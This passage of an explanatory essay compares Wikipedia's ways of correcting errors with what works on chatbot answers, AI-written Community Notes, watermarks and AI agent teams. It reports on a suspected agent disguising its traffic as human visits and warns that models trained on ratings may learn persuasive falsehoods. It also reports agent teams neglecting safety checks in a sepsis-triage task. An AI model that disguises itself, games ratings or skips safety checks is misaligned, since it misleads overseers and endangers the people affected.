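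The number of editors is harder to predict. People usually read Wikipedia before they edit it, so fewer readers could mean fewer new editors. But readers who only wanted to look up a date probably would never have started editing, and those who still visit may be the most likely to start. Estimating any loss of volunteers from a fall in page views requires knowing which readers left.

The 8% also reflects causes other than chatbots. Search engines now answer many questions on their own pages, and people's habits change for other reasons too. To isolate the effect of chatbots, researchers need a comparison, for example between topics that chatbots handle well and topics they handle badly, before and after a chatbot became available. Even then, chatbots might affect both groups, in which case the difference between them would understate the effect.

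Counts of human visits may also include programs that use residential proxies, like the suspected agent HermeneuticMind. If 5% of the visits now counted as human were automated, and none had been before, the true fall in human visits would be nearly 13%.

### Experienced editors, newcomers and ChatGPT

Chatbots can also bring people to Wikipedia or help existing editors do more. *LLMs in Wikipedia*, published in September 2025, draws on interviews with 16 editors, five of them by email, who had used language models, mostly ChatGPT, for their edits. Most were experienced editors. Only four reported fewer than 1,000 edits, and one had made more than 159,000.

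Experienced editors used the models for work they would otherwise have left alone. One got help with computer code for graphs because they had nobody else to ask. Another, who usually wrote about business, was editing an article about a vegetable when ChatGPT suggested a section on a hybrid that the article didn't mention. The editor checked the information before adding it. Others had the models reformat tables or name something they could only describe, and one used a model as an extra check for mistakes.

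Newcomers used the models more as teachers. One, who had to pay for transport to reach a library, asked a chatbot about a subject before deciding whether to go. Another, whose first language wasn't English, had ChatGPT proofread their writing. Both uses help people whom Wikipedia has often struggled to attract.

Newcomers had trouble judging what the model gave them. One had tried to get good content from ChatGPT but couldn't tell which parts to leave out, even after reading the text several times, until another editor pointed out the problem. An editor with 20 years' experience said that practice made it quick to accept or reject a suggestion, while a new user would just "accept, accept, accept".

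Other editors reacted very differently to newcomers and experienced editors who used AI. One newcomer submitted a draft and immediately got a message that it looked like the work of a language model and wasn't wanted. Another removed all the AI-generated text after someone spotted it. One experienced editor received warm praise for copyediting a section, though ChatGPT had done the work. Another rewrote the model's text so heavily that nobody noticed where it had come from.

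The researchers attribute the difference to expertise, since experienced editors know the rules and can make a model's text fit them. Expertise probably explains most of the difference, but reputation may also matter, because a patroller who sees a familiar name might look less closely. The interviews can't show how much each contributes, and nobody checked the participants' edits against their sources. A blind test could help distinguish the two effects by having editors judge the same passages without seeing who submitted them.

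Some evidence of better quality has the same weakness. One experienced participant thought their edits had improved over two years, because fewer people had to clean up after them. But people might also have made fewer corrections because the errors had become harder to see.

Even veterans could be suspected of using a language model. One reported being falsely accused and said that "being called out wrongly infuriated me", though one report isn't enough to tell how often this happens. Another participant thought the word "used" made the argument vague, since people who hear that someone "used" a language model may assume that they pasted in text without reading it.

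The study included only editors who had chosen to use language models. It also predates English Wikipedia's 2026 guideline, which affects the two groups unequally. The guideline still allows editors to ask a chatbot for sources or help with code, but it bans having one draft an article, which several participants said many newcomers did.

The researchers worry more about how newcomers learn. Newcomers have traditionally started with small jobs, such as fixing grammar, and picked up the rules from other editors' reactions. Someone who begins with a complete article from ChatGPT skips that stage and immediately has to make an experienced editor's decisions. The researchers suggest a model should instead lead beginners through the work, for example by asking which sources they would use before helping with any text. They haven't tested this, and they concede that some newcomers may want to write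 whole articles from the start, with or without a chatbot.

### Money, attribution and routine work

Wales wants AI companies to "pay their fair share", because their bots make millions of requests and the servers cost money. He told AFP in June 2026 that Wikipedia has signed agreements with several large technology companies and has started blocking some that don't behave. *L'enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l'IA* (Fines Schlumberger, 2026) describes similar pressure on web archives, software repositories and open collections of research.

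Payment is a fair way to cover server costs. It helps less with checking the 30,000 references, because unpaid volunteers do that work. Money could still help them indirectly, as it did when Wikimedia Korea paid for WikiVault, though that tool also gave Korean reviewers more to do.

A second proposal is for chatbots to name Wikipedia when they use it. Wikipedia's licenses require attribution, and AI systems don't respect this, according to *Construire un modèle de protection des contributions*, Wikimedia's summary of a talk for Wikimania 2026, the volunteers' conference. Claessens (2026) writes in *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?* that AI systems draw heavily on Wikipedia without always sending back readers, contributors or revenue. A link would at least give readers who doubt an answer a page where they can correct any error for everybody.

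Attribution could also show how old the article's text is and whether editors dispute it. If a chatbot had used the Mendeleev article during the hours when it was wrong, a careful reader could have seen the date of that version and checked the current one. A dispute warning would help because a chatbot can give a confident one-sentence answer to a question that editors have argued about at length on the talk page.

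The date of an article's last edit can mislead readers. The article on 70 Pine Street gave the wrong number of floors for about five years, and an edit to any other paragraph would have made the page look freshly updated. The age of the particular sentence, which software can work out from the edit history, would be more informative, but it wouldn't show how many people, if any, had checked the sentence. Dispute notices mark only the problems that somebody has noticed, so readers of the article on the Kashin silver mine would have seen no warning for years.

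The third remedy is to let software do more of the routine work. Wales thinks AI could alert editors to news they would otherwise miss on obscure subjects, but he would not let it edit articles directly because "you can't really trust it enough". Some evidence supports tools that leave the decision to a person. One such tool, CLAIRE, helped experienced editors find inconsistencies faster.

Many newcomers learned to edit by correcting grammar and formatting, which veterans find dull. If software does all of this work, veterans will save time but may eventually have fewer colleagues. The Wikimedia Foundation's trial with promotional language suggests a better arrangement, in which software finds the passages and newcomers decide how to fix them.

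## Which mechanisms can work on AI output

Each of Wikipedia's ways of correcting errors depends on some condition, such as the text staying the same long enough for a second person to read it. Chat answers, stored documents and trained models meet very different sets of these conditions.

| Mechanism | What it needs | Chat answer | Stored document | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public history | Old versions that anyone can compare | No, most chats are private | Yes, if the owner publishes them | Only whole releases, compared by testing |
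| Cheap reversal | An earlier text to restore | No, the next answer is new | Yes | No, going back undoes every other change too |
| Automatic triage | Examples that people have judged, and people to act on alarms | Yes, but only for the company | Yes | Partly, through tests of its answers |
| Source checking | A cited source that the checker can open | Yes, when the answer cites one | Yes, when it has citations | No |
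| Dispute between people who disagree | Several people reading the same words | Rarely | Yes | Only over its general behavior |
| Sanctions on accounts | A record of who wrote what, and someone able to stop them | Hardly, since the model is the author | Yes, for whoever posts it | Only by withdrawing the model |
| Production limits | A count of new texts and of reviews | Hardly, since users expect an answer | Yes | Yes, by delaying releases |
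| Outside appeal | An independent judge who can change the result | Rarely | Yes, if the owner allows it | Rarely |

Stored documents can meet all eight conditions, even when a model wrote them. A company with machine-written help pages could meet most of the conditions by running ordinary wiki software and letting its customers use it. Outside appeal is the hardest to arrange, because the owner has to give up some control. Croatian Wikipedia kept full edit histories, but its critics had nobody independent to show them to, and Grokipedia's readers can appeal only to the model that wrote the article.

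Automatic triage carries over to chat answers better than most of Wikipedia's other mechanisms. A company could run a program like ClueBot NG over its chatbot's conversations to look for answers that users objected to or that contradict a cited page. People would still have to check the answers it flagged and deal with whatever it missed. When ClueBot NG broke down, volunteers eventually caught most of the damage, but volunteers couldn't do that for private chats.

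Sanctions on accounts work because mistakes cluster by author. An editor who finds one invented source in an article has good reason to check the rest of its author's work. This applies to models too, perhaps more strongly, because every copy of a model has the same training. But withdrawing a model is more disruptive than blocking one careless editor because it affects everyone who uses the model, including for tasks it does well. A company is unlikely to do that over one wrong date. It could instead recheck the stored documents that the faulty version wrote, if it knows which ones they are.

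In chat, the rough equivalent of a production limit is declining to answer. Some models already decline far more often than others on factual questions they can't answer correctly.

### Why one correction need not change the next answer

Wikipedia's software can revert an edit without understanding the sentence, and every other article stays the same.

Suppose a chatbot gets Mendeleev's birth order wrong one time in three. If someone objects and gets a corrected answer, about 333 of the next thousand people who ask will still get a wrong one. An edit to the Wikipedia article changes what all of the next thousand readers see.

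The company that runs a chatbot can change its later answers, though less neatly than an editor can change a Wikipedia article. Correcting a page that the chatbot looks up helps only when the chatbot finds that page and bases its answer on it. The company can also add an instruction or a filter for one topic. If it trains the model further, it has to retest many unrelated questions in case their answers have changed too.

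A Wikipedia editor can confirm a correction by reloading the page, but confirming that a model's error has been repaired takes repeated tests. A model that is wrong one time in three will pass a single test two thirds of the time, but it will pass ten in a row less than 2% of the time, so ten correct answers in a row are decent evidence that something has changed. For an error that appears once in a hundred answers, a tester would need about 300 correct answers in a row to reach 95% confidence.

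### Who could repair the election answers

Several groups tested what chatbots told American voters before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, put real voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of a story by the broadcaster NPR, reports that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated in October. It also reports that 5.9% of the answers had errors that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

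In the NPR story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reports that Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used Claude's developer interface. The nonprofit said it had got comparable results on Claude's website.

In one error, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones. A voter who got this answer was unlikely to notice, since someone who knew the deadlines would have had no reason to ask. Local election officials would have spotted the error immediately, but they don't see other people's chats. If the same deadlines had been in a Wikipedia article, any official who read it could have corrected them for everyone.

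The testers could see the errors because they asked many questions and had the right answers for comparison. They couldn't fix the errors, though. NPR's story appeared the day before the election, after registration had closed in many states.

People who ask an AI about the same election race may get different errors. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes researchers who are studying this variation and thought it was too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias.

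OpenAI has tried to correct ChatGPT's election answers at their source. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that ChatGPT now draws on data from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles deadlines, polling places and other requirements with state and local officials. If an emergency moves a polling place on election day, Democracy Works can pass on the change quickly. This arrangement gives chat answers a shared text, which they otherwise lack, so the people responsible for that text can correct an error once.

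Supplying a chatbot with trusted data helps only if the chatbot uses it. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test of six chatbots with addresses in every US county. Among more than 3,000 voter guides, one from ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist, and one from Claude wrongly listed local Wyoming politicians as candidates for federal office. OpenAI and Anthropic both had partners supplying trusted election data, but the chatbots still made significant errors, often because they cited websites that seemed to be AI-generated. Some of ChatGPT's answers may predate the October update, since the results were published nine days after it.

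The size of the problem depends partly on what testers count. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found fault with 29% of answers to general questions in English, but more than half of those were incomplete or unclear. Only about 12% were inaccurate or outdated, which is close to the 13.9% in the other test. CyberScoop describes follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in which two models made no errors. Yet ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time. A list that leaves out a candidate contains no false statement to revert, and a voter who hasn't heard of the candidate can't tell from the list that anyone is missing.

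A link to the official election website would let voters check a chatbot's election answer against a page that officials maintain. Chatbots pointed voters to those sites in fewer than half of nearly 1,000 answers from fall 2025 and winter 2026, according to the States United Democracy Center.

### Notes that AI writes and people rate

The largest attempt to combine AI writing with human correction is Community Notes, a program on the social network X in which volunteers attach short, sourced notes to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and X shows it to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), some of whom work on the program, proposed letting AI write notes while only people rate them. They argued that trust in a note comes from the people who rate it,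 regardless of who wrote it.

The software that combines the ratings tries to explain each one like this:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

"Helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. Suppose the average rating is 0.5, no rater is unusually generous, and right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1 and left-leaning raters −1. Nine right-leaning raters call a note helpful and one left-leaning rater doesn't. Giving the note a slant of 0.5 and a helpfulness of 0 fits all ten ratings exactly, so X would not show it, despite its 90% approval. If the left-leaning rater had also called it helpful, a slant of 0 and a helpfulness of 0.5 would fit. The real calculation also lowers the score of notes with few ratings.

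X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025. In an early count, eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes shown each day, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes shown, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that by June a single system, the Community Writer, wrote 52%. They built the system at SpaceXAI, which also owns Grokipedia.

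Whether AI notes are more likely than human ones to be shown on X depends on the comparison. From September 2025 to March 2026, X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. But when Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, X showed 13.1% of its notes and 18.0% of human notes on the same posts.

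Both results partly reflect which posts the notes were on and when they appeared. People can write notes on any post, including ones that few raters will see, while AI writers could choose only from posts that users had flagged. That difference raises the AI share in R Street's count. On the posts that Li and Bakker studied, people had usually written their notes before the AI did, so the median human note had 51 ratings and the median AI note had 22. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, 0.21 against 0.18. Raters of different political leanings tended to prefer the AI notes, though the advantage was smaller among raters on the right.

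A helpful rating doesn't prove that a note is true. Raters praised the AI notes' sources and neutral language, but among those who criticized a note, 24% called it incorrect when AI had written it and 23% when a person had. They were more likely to call an AI note unnecessary, often because the model had taken a joke literally. Li and Bakker compared the quality of the websites cited but did not check whether the notes were accurate.

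Li and colleagues warned that a model trained to earn good ratings might learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong. The Community Writer makes this worth testing, because SpaceXAI trained one of its models on what people had previously found helpful. Experts could check a random sample of the notes X has shown, without knowing who wrote them. An earlier study found that 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but that was before AI wrote any.

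The program also has production limits that respond to quality. A new AI writer has to pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes. After that, its daily limit depends on this score:

hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated unhelpful) ÷ all its recent notes

The hit rate excludes undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. An AI writer with 25 helpful notes, 5 unhelpful ones and 70 undecided has a hit rate of 20% and may submit 500 notes a day. At 10%, it may submit only 50. The average for human writers, calculated in roughly the same way, is 1.4%. By contrast, Korean Wikipedia's daily limit on WikiVault is the same for careful and careless translators.

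Even so, ratings are scarce. A note effectively needs ten ratings before X can show it, and 54% of undecided notes have fewer. The Community Writer saves ratings by skipping posts that seem unlikely to need a note and by deleting its own notes when early ratings are poor, sometimes after only three. In its largest feed, it skipped 83% of the posts, including about a quarter of those where people had written notes that X later showed. Human writers can still cover the skipped posts. In June, 30% of the posts with a note on display had no AI-proposed note.

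Since February 2026, X has also let people suggest improvements to notes that Grok drafts. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that the suggestions made notes more helpful, especially when someone challenged the draft's main claim. Grok mostly adopted suggestions that corrected facts or added context, and rarely those that gave subjective judgments about whether a post needed a note. X showed fewer of these joint notes than of those written by people or AI alone, partly because too few people rated them.

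The same company's model, Grok, writes for both Grokipedia and Community Notes on X. Grok also judges the corrections to Grokipedia, whereas people with opposing views judge its notes on X, and their rating data are public. That makes X's system much easier to correct, although one company's software now decides which notes many of the raters see. Rating by people with opposing views also suits posts and notes because everyone reads the same words. It can't be used on a private chat answer that only one person has received.

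### Reports from outside the company

Outsiders who find a flaw in a chatbot often have no good way to get it fixed. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting the system that software companies use for security holes. Researchers would fill in a standard report. Companies would run programs to receive these reports and promise not to punish people who investigate in good faith. A shared center would pass each report to every company whose model might have the same flaw.

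For the Michigan error, a useful report would give the question, the model and its version, the date, the official deadline, and how many answers were checked and how many were wrong. Without those counts, a developer who asks once and gets the right date might close the case. Sharing the report matters too, since several chatbots may have used the same bad website.

There is some evidence that outside testing helps. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, based on tests from 2024, says its research substantially improved Copilot's safeguards against election misinformation in German. That is the researchers' own assessment, and they studied other chatbots much less because they couldn't get the data. Earlier criticism may also have contributed to the error-free answers in the three states CyberScoop covered, but the models had changed in many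 other ways by then.

A reporting system would make chatbots more like Wikipedia in one respect, because people outside the company, such as an official in Michigan, could report errors. The company would still decide whether to act, but if it published the reports, its responses to them and the results of later tests, outsiders could see which problems it had not addressed. Researchers discovered Grokipedia's backlog through its log, but the log didn't oblige anyone to clear it.

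### Marks of origin

Both WikiVault and Community Notes mark what AI has written. WikiVault's edit tag let Korean editors count its translations and organize a review. R Street could count AI notes because X's public data identify the accounts that write them, and raters on X also see a label on each AI note. These marks work because the platform adds them when someone publishes the text, but text that a person copies out of a chatbot has no such mark.

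A developer can mark AI-generated text through the model's choice of words. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described one method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model chooses each word, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two parts and nudges the model toward one of them. Readers don't notice the mark, but someone with the key can count the favored words. If the parts are equal, a 200-word passage by a person should contain about 100 favored words, give or take 7. A passage with 140 is almost certainly marked.

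A watermark is much stronger evidence of AI authorship than frequent use of "moreover", but it doesn't always work. Short answers contain too few words to detect it reliably, and the software can't steer a model away from a word like "thirteenth" when that is the right answer. Rewriting the text weakens the mark, and people who run a downloadable model on their own computers can leave it out.

Marks and detectors also change how people use AI. *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, by Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), models a writer who decides how much of a text to leave to AI and how much to disguise afterwards. The writer wants a good text, little work and no penalty from a detector:

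benefit = quality − penalty if detected − cost of own writing − cost of disguise

A detector would often reduce AI use, but it could also increase it. Suppose somebody writes half of an article by hand because the model's style is too flowery. A detector that penalizes flowery style gives this person a reason to edit it out of the model's text. That removes the model's main drawback, so they may let it write the whole article. Other people may use AI less to avoid detection, and their work may get worse because they lose something the AI did well.

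The researchers prove that both effects can happen but don't show how common they are. They did find one predicted pattern in real data: words typical of AI became more common in research abstracts, then less common. This fits what Wikipedia's editors have noticed about "delve". The pattern is a reason to use marks mainly for choosing what to check, as Wiki Education does when it asks for quotations. Authors have less reason to hide where their text came from if it can be restored once its sources are found to support it.

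### Can AI agents replace the community?

If there are too few people to review AI output, other AI agents could do it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) is a warning about how to organize them. It compared single agents with teams in which every agent ran on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

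The basic team had eight programmers and a manager who divided the work. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than a single agent's did. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 5 with the older Opus 4.1. More capable models didn't always have larger gaps. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points.

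In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it was missing patients, or fix the problem when they noticed it. They tended to stick to their own part. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the gap fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for these behaviors. This fits diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The link was weaker in the news task.

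Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems. A group chat didn't reliably help either. The best results came from making one agent the safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, and having the manager write down the safety requirements first.

The researchers also tried something like Wikipedia's arrangement, telling every programmer to fix any safety problem anywhere in the program. That didn't reliably close the gap either, so letting anyone fix errors doesn't seem to be enough by itself. Wikipedia's volunteers choose their pages, often because they care about the subject, and they bring different knowledge and opinions. Agents that run on the same model may all overlook the same errors. Five checkers that each miss 20% of errors would together miss only about one in 3,000 if their misses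 were independent, but still 20% if they all missed the same ones.

The study doesn't measure factual errors, and it tested only Claude models, so a mixed team checking an encyclopedia might behave differently. The successful arrangement also gives a lead agent a power that Wikipedia gives no editor, a general right to overrule the others on content. Croatian Wikipedia shows what can go wrong when a few people have that power in practice. A lead agent would be less worrying if people outside the team could inspect and reverse its decisions.

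### When software can settle the question

In mathematics, software can sometimes check a result without a community's judgment. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long, and one person reading ten lines a minute would need about 14 years of full-time work to finish it. But it was in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, as they announced in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of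 the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that his computer checks also confirmed it.

Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the earlier ones under fixed rules, so nobody had to ask whether Claude is usually reliable. People still had to check that the final statement was the Riemann hypothesis, which is a far smaller job than checking the proof.

Very little in an encyclopedia can be checked entirely by a program, though some facts come fairly close. Each state sets its own voter registration deadline, so a program could compare a chatbot's answer with the official date before the voter sees it. Mendeleev's birth order is harder to check because biographies disagree, and a program would need a way to determine which one is right. Editors of the article on the Jasenovac concentration camp must also decide how much space to give a fringe estimate of the number of victims. No official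 list contains the answer to that question, and better reasoning alone would not produce an answer that everybody accepts.

### Work that a better model would not take over

People do much of Wikipedia's work only because software isn't yet good enough at it. Patrollers review edits that ClueBot NG can't reliably classify, and editors check citations by hand because automated checkers raise too many false alarms. If a model did these jobs more accurately than volunteers, there would be little reason not to use it, except that newcomers learn by doing them.

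Other decisions are about what a community is willing to accept. A better bot would wrongly revert fewer newcomers while catching the same amount of vandalism, but someone would still have to decide how many wrongful reverts to accept in order to catch more. Korean editors had to decide how many translations a person could publish, and English Wikipedia's editors had to decide whether they wanted machine-written articles at all. A model could work out the consequences of each option and draft the rule, but the people who have to live under it may still reasonably want a say.

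Li and colleagues make a similar argument for keeping AI out of the ratings on Community Notes. They may well be right, but their claim that trust comes from human raters needs a direct test. Researchers could show people the same notes, tell half that volunteers had approved them and half that a model had, and compare how much each group trusts the notes. If both groups trusted them equally, the case for human raters would depend more on accuracy and on who controls the model.

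Appeals are the hardest case, because human judges aren't always fair. Someone blocked on Croatian Wikipedia might have had a fairer hearing from almost any current model than from the administrators. A community could have a model decide appeals, perhaps one from a company with no stake in the dispute. The community would have to agree on who picks the model and writes its instructions, and anyone who lost an appeal would need a way to challenge those choices.
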